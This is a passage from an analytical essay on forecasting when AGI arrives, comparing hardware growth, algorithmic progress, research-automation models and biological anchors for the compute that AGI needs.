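The chess example is also weaker than it looks. Deep Blue's victory shows which method won first, but with enough knowledge its massive hardware was unnecessary, because good software could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. However, Stockfish's programmers acquired much of that knowledge by testing proposed changes in huge numbers of computer games, which took a lot of computing power.

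The lesson also depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper and more plentiful. If that growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, a method that needs a thousand times more compute takes two decades to become affordable, and building knowledge into systems stays worthwhile for much longer.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued for studying the brain in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and the space of possible designs is so large that a working example helps to narrow the search. They wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms without copying its cells in detail. They also argued that if brains turn out to use an algorithm engineers already have, that algorithm is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and worth further work.

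One of their examples is experience replay, in which a program stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. DeepMind used it in a program that learned to play Atari games, and they compared it to the way the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, replays recent events during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in the early 1990s to make better use of limited data. A resemblance to the brain does not show that brain research produced the idea, and people who know both fields will tend to find such resemblances when they write histories.

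Their argument is stronger for abilities that AI still lacks. Engineers can use trial and error to improve what they can measure, but an example of a system that learns continually from little data is most useful where they don't know what to try.

### Byrnes on the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects much more from studying the brain. He thinks that most of it, including the cortex, learns from scratch. A learning rule is usually far simpler than what it produces. For example, the code that trains an image classifier is short, but researchers have spent years trying to understand the resulting classifiers. On this view, most of cognitive science describes adult minds, which are like trained models, so people building AGI can skip it and study the brain's learning algorithm instead. Byrnes thinks that once people understand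 that algorithm, AGI would take far less computing power than today's training runs.

At Moravec's later estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a human brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in twenty years, which is one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If a machine could learn as efficiently as that, available hardware has been powerful enough for years, and AGI becomes feasible as soon as someone finds the algorithm. This is McCarthy's position, with the added guess that the missing discovery is a more efficient way to learn.

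The inference from the brain to R has weak points. Foals walk within hours of birth, so evolution can clearly build in useful structure. If it also tuned the cortex in ways that matter, engineers have to repeat some of that search. Children learn from teachers and by acting on the world, so their efficiency may partly reflect better data. Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, we can't infer from the existence of brains when it will be discovered, since neuroscientists have always had brains to study.

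Byrnes's route may also depend on hardware more than it appears to. Gradient descent was in use for decades before people learned to train deep networks well, and they learned largely by training them. Getting a correct sketch of the cortex's learning rule to work would probably take similar experimentation. But if the rule needs as little computing power as Byrnes expects, researchers could run those experiments on a small cluster, and limits on large training runs would hardly delay them.

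### Shulman's objection to separate factors

Carl Shulman, commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, challenged the idea that hardware and knowledge are separate factors. He described AI progress as a function of computing power, human research effort and elapsed time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thought computing power accounted for more of the progress.

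He argued in part that compute lets researchers run more experiments and leads them to algorithms that use it well. It also lets them train networks that were previously too expensive, and refine the functions chess programs use to judge positions. He concluded that forecasters should use compute, labour and time together but give most of their attention to compute.

Kosoy answered that labour can matter even when it grows slowly. A research team of constant size keeps making discoveries, and the number of researchers affects how fast knowledge grows. This is correct, so comparing how much two inputs have grown isn't enough to compare their contributions.

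Shulman replied that other evidence could separate them. He pointed to tests of old and new software on old and new machines, to shocks such as the arrival of general-purpose computing on graphics chips, and to data on how well compute and labour predict the results of individual papers. He thought this evidence mostly showed hardware contributing the larger share. The chess tests alone don't settle the question, because their results change with the standard of play.

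While questioning Mark Xu's model, Kosoy also raised the extreme possibility that researchers always find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. K would then depend only on H, and the three factors would reduce to two. She doubted that such a smooth relationship would persist across very different algorithms.

In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman recommended studying input-output curves, which relate the effort put into chips or software to the resulting improvement. Economists have a standard formula for such curves.

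### A production function for ideas

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model productivity growth. Applied to software, it is

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ,

where θ is a constant and I is research effort. The model of a compute slowdown by Whitfill and colleagues uses the same equation, with experiment compute alone as the effort. A is again the efficiency of algorithms, so if a gain in it carries over to the scale that AGI needs, doubling A halves R.

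If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some teams duplicate each other's work. If β is positive, research has diminishing returns, and the proportional growth rate, θA^(−β)I^λ, falls as A rises because researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving harder ones.

If β = λ = 1, the formula makes dA/dt constant for a team of constant size. A team that triples efficiency in the first year therefore raises it from 1 to 3, then to 5 and 7. The team keeps making progress, as Kosoy said it would, but the yearly growth factor drops from 3 to 1.7 and then 1.4. To keep tripling efficiency every year, the team would have to triple its effort every year too.

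The ratio r = λ/β links steady growth in effort to growth in efficiency. Economists call it the returns to research effort, and Erdil and colleagues estimated it for several kinds of software.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
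| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest. Every field except chess had only one figure for progress over about a decade, and the result depends on who counts as a researcher. For the whole American economy, 66 years of productivity data could not rule out that the number of researchers made no difference. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so steadily that the data hardly distinguished λ from β.

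Chess is the one case where the data show that effort mattered. Effort here means the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day. This measures experiment compute more than labour, so the result supports Shulman. Dividing the growth in efficiency (55% a year) by the growth in tests (23% a year) gives r = 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full history, so this shortcut can easily mislead. Part of Stockfish's progress came in a single jump in 2020, when its programmers added a small neural network, an idea that came from outside ordinary testing.

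### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Research effort combines labour L with experiment compute E, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. A common formula is

I = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. If σ = 0, researchers and experiments go together like drivers and taxis, and extra drivers without taxis are useless. If σ = 1, the formula becomes E^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. With σ above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

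Suppose that γ = 0.5 and a laboratory suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers with the same computing power.

| σ | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling however many researchers join, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling here is exactly 2. There is no ceiling if σ is above 1. Several models assume that σ equals 1. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) does this by using a Cobb-Douglas formula, with computers as capital and researchers as labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also sets σ to 1, but notes that laboratories would need to spend more on scientists if compute replaced them less easily.

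Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% change in relative prices changes the ratio of compute to researchers by σ%, regressing that ratio on relative prices recovers σ. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers readily replace each other.

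They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run instead of by FLOP, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With this definition, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers, like taxis and drivers, can't replace each other.

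So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data were also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute and set it to a third of training compute for every company and year. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which would make research compute much larger than training compute. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but it distorts both estimates if the true ratio changed over time. The distortion is worse for the estimate near zero, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. I would put little weight on either estimate.

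For each of 36 innovations, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments. The models in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of calculating the same result, although some of these needed many chips for a short test. He estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s.

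This suggests that researchers can discover a great deal with little computing power, but the requirement has been rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the field's total use. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to limit their use, so they may have used much more than they needed.

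Counting innovations equally also hides how much some of them depend on large experiments. The advantage of Chinchilla scaling, for example, appears only in large runs. Generating ideas and testing them on small models probably takes little compute, while finding out which of them work at the frontier takes a lot. If so, σ varies with the kind of discovery, and its value for research as a whole is neither 2.58 nor zero.

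### What a link between the rates does to the date

Ho and Whitfill provide figures for a worked example in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). At OpenAI after late 2022, spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They put growth in software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold), and compute's share of the research budget at about two-thirds. If that share measures how much compute matters to research, effort grew at

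0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15,

with compute supplying three-quarters of the growth. The returns to effort are then 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

If spending on chips can only keep pace with the economy, computing power grows 1.38-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.32). If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, effort then grows at 0.50 instead of 1.15, and efficiency eventually improves 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. This lowers a from 0.48 to 0.21. With h at 0.14 and a gap of six orders of magnitude, the wait is 17 years. Treating the rates as independent would leave a at 0.48 and give a wait of just under 10 years.

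The example assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function and skips the years that progress takes to settle at its new rate, which makes the contrast too sharp. It also assumes that a company can keep more than doubling its staff every year, which none can, and this has the opposite effect. The slowdown is milder if compute and researchers replace each other more easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, and the wait is longer if they replace each other less easily.

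### AI systems as researchers

Until recently, L consisted of skilled human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly. AI systems that do research turn computing power into labour, and making them more efficient produces more labour from the same chips. In the extreme case, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips or human staff.

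In the simplest model, if research effort is proportional to A because more efficient AI means more AI researchers, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* frames the question as whether this feedback outweighs diminishing returns. The estimates in the table of returns lie on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, which measures effort by the number of published papers, is 1.89.

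Experiment compute changes the result because it stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. In the Cobb-Douglas case, only labour's share of the effort takes part in the feedback, so a third of r has to exceed 1. That reduces 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all the central estimates below the threshold. The prospects are worse if σ is below 1. Better algorithms might help by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more of them, but not if each experiment has to be as large as a frontier run. Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of historical data will settle the matter. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

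Tadepalli models a different obstacle, the research tasks that AI cannot do. His model divides research into tasks that need one another, with σ between tasks set to 0.61. AI performs a share α of them, and people do the rest. Even if AI labour on the automated tasks were free and unlimited, research output could rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Automating half the tasks allows at most a 5.9-fold increase, and automating 90% allows about a 370-fold increase. An explosion therefore needs AI to take over new tasks quickly and to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. If AI only becomes more efficient, people remain the bottleneck, and if it only takes over new tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more of them.

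He used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast α grows. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same distribution as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His range for the underlying parameter puts that share anywhere from 30% to 73%. The assumption that the distributions match is a large one, because METR chose tasks that people could time and score, and choosing which experiment to run is hard to score.

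Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. This amounts to assuming that experiments never limit progress, so the figure is probably too high for the real world.

The most direct evidence on α comes from AI companies themselves. Favaro and Wright (2026) of Anthropic divided its model R&D into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. By Anthropic's account in September 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take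 a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements.

By Tadepalli's formula, if AI fully performed 26% of the tasks at no cost, research labour would become at most 2.2 times as productive. If labour has a third of the weight and experiment compute stays the same, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.3. The true effect should be smaller, since "leads" still involves human supervision. A 1.3-fold speed-up would turn threefold yearly progress into about fourfold. Published estimates of the yearly rate differ by far more than this, so AI could already be accelerating algorithmic progress by this amount without any existing measurement showing it.

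Individual discoveries by AI are easier to verify but harder to generalise from. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. If the field progresses threefold a year, it gains that much in about three days. A system that made such a discovery every day would matter a great deal, but one example doesn't show how often such discoveries happen.

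Cunningham and Shetty (2026), whom Tadepalli discusses, compare research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. If AI labour is abundant, it will quickly strip the lower branches, and further progress will then depend on people or on AI that can reach higher. A burst of discoveries after a new model arrives would therefore be weak evidence of lasting acceleration.

Automating research would also make new knowledge depend more on computing power. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that a fivefold cut in computing power would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if humans did the research, and about 3.5 if AI did all of it. The slowdown would be greater with AI because a laboratory would lose researchers as well as experiments.

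## What do the brain and evolution say about the computing power AGI needs?

The human brain is the only uncontested example of general intelligence, and it evolved through a process that required no understanding of cognition. Forecasters therefore use biology to estimate R, the computing power that AGI needs. A biological anchor is an estimate of R based on the brain, a human lifetime or the history of evolution.

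Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked how fast a computer must be, in FLOP/s, to run a mind like ours. Later anchors are estimates of the total FLOP needed to produce such a mind.

### The speed of a brain

Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can simply measure a brain's FLOP/s. Moravec took a part of the nervous system whose job people understood, asked what a computer needs to do the same job, and scaled up. He chose the retina. In his 1998 version of the argument, it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

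10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 operations per second.

The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and about a hundred thousand times its volume. Scaling up the retina's computation by neuron count gives 10^12 operations per second for the whole brain, and scaling by volume gives 10^14. Moravec used the higher figure in 1998, and his 1988 figure, 10^13, lies between the two. His method sensibly counts the useful result and ignores how cells achieve it. But it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina, and nobody could check this without knowing how to program the rest.

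Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so this assumes that every connection is working at its maximum rate. Most neurons fire far less often.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used average activity instead. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the debate, summarises the central calculation. The brain has about 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons), a spike passes through each about once a second, and each spike is equivalent to about one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He estimated 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, so the top of the range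 allows for about 50 FLOP per spike.

The amount of computation per spike is the least certain of these inputs. Some computation seems to happen in dendrites, the branches that carry signals into a neuron. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial neural network with five to eight layers to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. If thought depends on all of that detail, one FLOP per spike is far too low an estimate.

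Learning might also take more computation than the estimates allow. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky thinks it quite possible that biologists have overlooked a computationally demanding process inside neurons, such as the changes that strengthen a synapse. His imagined Moravec replies that these changes are too slow and local to add much. Both reject the idea that a computer must simulate every molecule of neurotransmitter. Copying a particular person's brain might require that much detail, but building a working AGI would not.

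### From one lifetime to all of evolution

A newborn brain already runs at roughly full speed but can do almost no professional work, so a complete estimate has to include the computation used in learning. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She based these estimates on the methods of 2020, so her figures estimate R at that year's knowledge level.

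Her lifetime anchor multiplies Carlsmith's central figure by the time an intelligent person takes to become fully productive, about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times a human lifetime's computation. Cotra expected AGI to need more than a lifetime's computation, and she put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27. GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit useful structure, such as a grasp of faces or language, that a model would have to learn. Cotra then largely ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used or could easily have bought, which raised the median to about 10^28.

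If babies do inherit much of what they need, the cost of producing intelligence includes the search that found it. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra dates these to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the computation under way at any moment she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10^21 of them are alive at once, and she allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, because the best-studied species has some 7,500 synapses. The total is

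10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Letting worms stand for all animals is less strange than it sounds. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each total 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were no people for most of those 600 million years.

Yudkowsky's figure for evolution, 10^43, comes from a calculation he saw online around 2006, and he says he has forgotten the exact number. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's figure as 10^45, but her report gives 10^41. The larger number matches a separate estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) includes in its survey of criticisms. Erdil started from solar energy and converted it into FLOP at the minimum energy per operation that physics allows, though no known organism computes that efficiently.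 Ahuja and Schmidt substituted the efficiency of the human brain and then of the whole human body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, both close to Cotra's 10^41.

### A neural network the size of a brain

Cotra relied most on a third approach, which imagines that developers scale up the neural networks of 2020 until they match the brain. The cost of training is the cost of each sample multiplied by the number of samples:

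training FLOP = (F × H) × (K × P^α).

F is the computation the model performs in a subjective second (the amount of thinking a person does in one second), H is the number of subjective seconds in each sample, and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from a fitted rule for how much data a model of a given size needs.

She set F at 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because she expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than brains. To get P, she noted that existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and that a model working at human speed should run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Multiplying these gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, and dividing F by that gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

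In a worked example for a smaller model, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values a brain-sized model needs about 6 × 10^14 samples. If each sample lasts 32 seconds, training takes

10^16 × 32 × 6 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

In the full calculation, she gave the inputs probability distributions, and the median for this case was lower, at 10^31. The median was 3 × 10^34 for samples of about nine hours and 10^38 for samples of about a year.

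So the estimate depends heavily on H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. H is the time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. (METR's time horizon is a different measure, which concerns finished models.) Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution refined that ability over generations that lasted months or years.

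She also saw ways to shorten H. A teacher can judge a step long before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A model might also do a long task by chaining together short steps it has already learned.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that experience has ruled out the short version, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. It also argues that the year-long version is unlikely, because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year. The second argument is reasonable, but the first rests on a confusion between the length of the training samples and the length of the tasks. If models trained on short samples learn to do long tasks, short samples may be enough.

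Cotra's genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but replaces the number of synapses with the amount of information in human DNA, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Assuming one parameter per byte and training samples that each span several years, the median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

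She was sceptical of it herself. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, so by this reasoning a model with roughly a mouse's ability to learn should have cost only a few million dollars to train in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that pick up complex new skills quickly. Genome size is also a poor guide to intelligence. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

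### One scale, from evolution to a single brain

Multiplying each estimate of the brain's speed by 10^9 seconds puts all the anchors in the same unit.

| Anchor | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One lifetime at Moravec's 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 |
| One lifetime at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| One lifetime at Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^25 |
| *Grok 4, for comparison* | 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, before and after ruling out small amounts | 10^27 and 10^28 |
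| Brain-sized network, samples of about 30 seconds | 10^31 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 |
| Brain-sized network, samples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Brain-sized network, samples of about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10^41 |

Carlsmith's lifetime estimate and Cotra's evolution estimate are 17 orders of magnitude apart. R falls as people learn, so it doesn't make sense to average them as if they were rival guesses at one fixed quantity. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky therefore suggests that anyone who insists on biological anchors should read them as a spectrum. His researchers of 1960, who could only rerun evolution, would need the computation listed at the bottom of the table, while people who know a great deal would need little more than the computation of one brain.

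He credits gradient descent with a saving of ten orders of magnitude, which lowers his figure from 10^43 to 10^33. The same saving lowers Cotra's figure from 10^41 to 10^31, her anchor for short samples. On this reading, R passes through the level of the brain-sized network as it falls.

Her model already includes part of this idea, since most of her probability lies between the lifetime and evolution anchors and shifts downwards as methods improve. But in her model the evolution anchor can fall by only about five orders of magnitude by 2100, less than a third of the distance to the lifetime anchor.

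The low end of the spectrum is hard to place because Yudkowsky describes it as the computing power needed to run one brain. That is a rate, which gives a total only over a chosen length of time. A lifetime is the natural choice if AGI has to learn as a child does. If people knew enough to write most of a mind directly, as programmers once wrote chess programs, AGI would need little training, and the total could be far below 10^22. AGI may also arrive while R is still near the middle of the spectrum. The spectrum shows which way R moves, but Yudkowsky advises against using it to estimate how fast.

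### Does consumption by biology tell us about consumption by machines?

Yudkowsky considers both ends of the spectrum bad anchors. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is obviously useless because brains use energy to pump ions through membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. He argues that comparing computation has the same flaw, and that it only looks better because we don't know how brains or future AGIs use computation. If we knew, he thinks we would see differences just as large.

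Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example, in which a Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that people will build spaceships once they can build ships as big as the Moon.

However, computation is connected to intelligence in a way that size isn't connected to space travel. With enough computation, a programmer who knows very little can rerun evolution or search every line of play in a game. Extra watts alone, by comparison, don't make a slow computer faster. A brain's computation is therefore some evidence about R, though how much is an open question.

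The brain's computing power would be strong evidence of what AGI needs under Kosoy's extreme possibility, in which researchers soon find the best algorithm for whatever computing power they have. They would then match the brain when their computers reached its computing power, or sooner if the brain's algorithm is poor. Computers reached Moravec's estimate for the brain in the early 2000s and no AGI followed, so either his estimate was too low or researchers don't find algorithms that quickly.

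Another explanation of Moravec's failure is that he counted only the computation needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to train one. Under Cotra's anchor for nine-hour samples, training the networks she imagined would take about 100 billion years at 10^16 FLOP/s, while a person needs 32 years. But most of that difference comes from the inefficiency of the assumed training method. A child's brain doesn't have this inefficiency, unless evolution is counted as part of the child's training.

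**The evolution anchor** probably overstates the computing power designers need. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of the worms in the calculation contributed nothing to the human brain. Designers could use smaller populations and clearer signals of success, as Cotra acknowledges. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn cut the weight on this anchor to 3% because evolutionary search is so inefficient. Yudkowsky thought the figure absurdly high when he first saw it, years before gradient descent became the standard method. Rerunning evolution was appealing because it required no idea of how to design a mind, but he expected people to have some ideas.

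The evolutionary anchor could also be too low, because it counts only the computation done by neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that animals evolved in a complex environment, which a computer would have to simulate too. Jennifer Lin adds that a rerun of evolution would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to that environment, and a way to vary the brains' design. She thought the simulation might take a significant fraction of the total computation. The anchor would only double if the simulation took half of the total, but would rise a hundredfold if it took 99%. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take about 10^60 FLOP, by one estimate in the survey.

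Much depends on how detailed the environment has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the simplest environment that could produce intelligence and made little headway. They also noticed that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have done with less, which would defeat the purpose of the anchor.

The estimate of evolution's computation might also be too low because our planet may have been lucky. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so we can't tell from our own history how lucky it was. If evolution produces intelligence on only one suitable planet in a million, our history shows only the computation used in one lucky run. Anyone starting again should expect to need about a million runs, or 10^47 FLOP, which is the top of the range Ahuja and Schmidt report from Erdil's argument.

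These corrections change the estimated computing power for a method that developers are unlikely ever to use. They matter mainly to someone who thinks no method that needs much less computing power than evolution will work. Cotra estimated a chance of about 10% that 2020 methods would need more than her evolution anchor.

### Could a mind use less computation than a brain?

Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind as capable as ours using fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One reason is serial speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so neuroscientists estimate that anything the brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than about 100 consecutive steps. A chip can take a billion steps a second. A fast serial machine can carry out parallel operations one after another, but adding slow processors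 can't speed up a chain in which each step needs the previous result. The brain may therefore use huge numbers of neurons to compensate for its slowness.

The logic is sound, but the size of the saving depends on how much of thinking consists of such chains. AI has so far made limited use of the advantage, since an H100 gets its 10^15 FLOP/s by doing about half a million operations at once. Reasoning models, however, work through long chains of steps, and the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training suggests that there is something to gain.

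His second reason is **precision**. Synapses are noisy, and it takes many of them to do what a few transistors do exactly. At Carlsmith's central figure, someone who takes five seconds to add 16,986 and 11,398 uses about 5 × 10^15 operations on a sum that a chip does in one. But neural networks benefit little from exactness. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and even 8-bit ones in training, with little loss of quality. An AGI could use exact arithmetic whenever it helped, but this would probably save much less computation on recognising objects or judging an argument than on adding numbers.

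Yudkowsky also argues from thermodynamics. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes cells' fuel, is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are younger, and he estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum. General intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he infers that evolution has not had time to make our mental software efficient either.

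This argument is weaker than it looks, because energy per operation and operations per thought are different quantities. A brain that wastes energy pumping ions may still use its operations well. Chips are also less energy-efficient than brains. An H100 draws about 700 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s, 35 times the brain's power for the same nominal rate. That leaves the point about age, which makes it plausible that our newest abilities are inefficient but doesn't establish by how much.

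Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts is a reason for caution. Cotra reports that the machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. She relied partly on this comparison when she assumed that AI would be less efficient than brains. But the comparison covers machines that people have built, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what a very knowledgeable builder could do. R may eventually fall below a brain's computation even if the first AGI needs more. Yudkowsky accepts that the first AGI could use either more or less hardware than a human brain.

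Chess is the clearest evidence that he is right about some kinds of thinking. A 1994 personal computer running modern software could match Kasparov with about 10^8 operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, Kasparov's brain performed ten million times as many. Even if only a thousandth of his brain was working on the game, that part performed ten thousand times as many operations as the computer.

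However, evolution never selected people for playing chess, whereas it refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years. Those abilities have been much harder to match in robots. Law, programming and scientific research are as recent as chess, so brains may be just as inefficient at them, but people also do this work with far older abilities, such as understanding what they see and what other people want.

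## What do theory and existing AI systems say about the computing power AGI needs?

The theory of computation has a simplified version of the problem that R describes. Someone wants a program that does a certain job and can check whether a candidate does it, but doesn't know how to write one. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin found a search procedure that is close to the best possible for someone with no information about which programs might work.

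Levin's universal search gives every possible program a share of the available time, and each extra bit of length halves the share. If no program passes the check, the search doubles the total time and starts again. A program stuck in an endless loop does little harm, because it can use up only its own share. Suppose a program L bits long would pass, and running and checking it takes T steps. Apart from a constant factor, the search finds it, or another that works, within

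2^L × T steps.

For a 60-bit program that takes a million steps to test, this comes to about 10^24 steps. A clue that settles ten of the bits leaves 50 to find, which cuts the search by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, to about 10^21 steps. Any clue that eliminates all but one in 1,024 of the candidates is worth the same ten bits, even if it isn't part of the program.

Ray Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, described a version for searchers that already know something. He replaced 2^L with 1/P, where P is the probability the searcher assigns to the solution based on what it already knows. The search time is then T/P, which he called the "conceptual jump size". Without prior knowledge, P is about 2^(−L), so the two formulas agree. In his example, testing a solution takes a millionth of a second and P is 10^(−16), so the search takes over 300 years. If patterns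 in earlier solutions let the searcher describe the new one in half as many bits, P rises to 10^(−8) and the search takes 1.7 minutes.

R(K) behaves much like T/P. Each bit of relevant knowledge halves the computing power needed. Threefold algorithmic progress a year is therefore equivalent to learning 1.6 bits a year, and the ten orders of magnitude that Yudkowsky credits to gradient descent are equivalent to 33 bits. A small amount of the right knowledge can thus help more than decades of better hardware.

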